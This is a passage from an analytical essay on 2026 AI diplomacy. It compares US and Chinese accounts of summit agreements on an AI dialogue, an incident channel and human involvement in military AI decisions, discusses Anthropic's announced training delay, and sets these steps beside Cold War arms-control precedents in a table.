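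The official Chinese list of results from that visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. It does not define an incident or name the offices that would use the channel. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and gives the timing of another session as "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November.

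The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general and records no agreement about military operations. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together against AI's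 security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a specific commitment, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends this to every major military operation, but it sets a low standard for human involvement, which an officer would meet by approving a long list of targets drawn up by an AI system.

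Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found little of substance in Trump's account of the trip. Trump, Xi and President Putin offered little of substance on nuclear weapons either. They declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

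Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that keeping humans involved in military decisions had nothing to do with this competition, and that American companies needed to stay ahead. That week, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. An analyst quoted by Jacquesthibs considers the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

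The only actual limit came from a company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic acted alone, so the delay does not meet the conditions the company had set in June for a meaningful slowdown. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

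| Step in 2026 | Type | Nearest Cold War counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Communication | The 1958 conference on surprise attack, which had no agreed limit to negotiate |
| Channel for AI incidents | Communication | The 1963 hotline, and the 1971 promise to report unexplained nuclear incidents |
| Planned military memorandum on crises | Communication | The US-Soviet agreement of May 1972 on incidents at sea |
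| Human involvement in major military operations | Norm | The unwritten understanding that ended the Cuban missile crisis |
| "Joint guardrails" | Norm, with no content yet | Kosygin's agreement in principle in 1967 to discuss missiles |
| Anthropic's training delay | Limit on one company | The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in March 1958 |

Anthropic's delay covers much less than the Soviet test halt did, because Anthropic controls only its own models, while the Soviet government controlled every nuclear test in its country. A company that has just finished training a model may lose fairly little by pausing, but its rivals will rarely be at the same stage.
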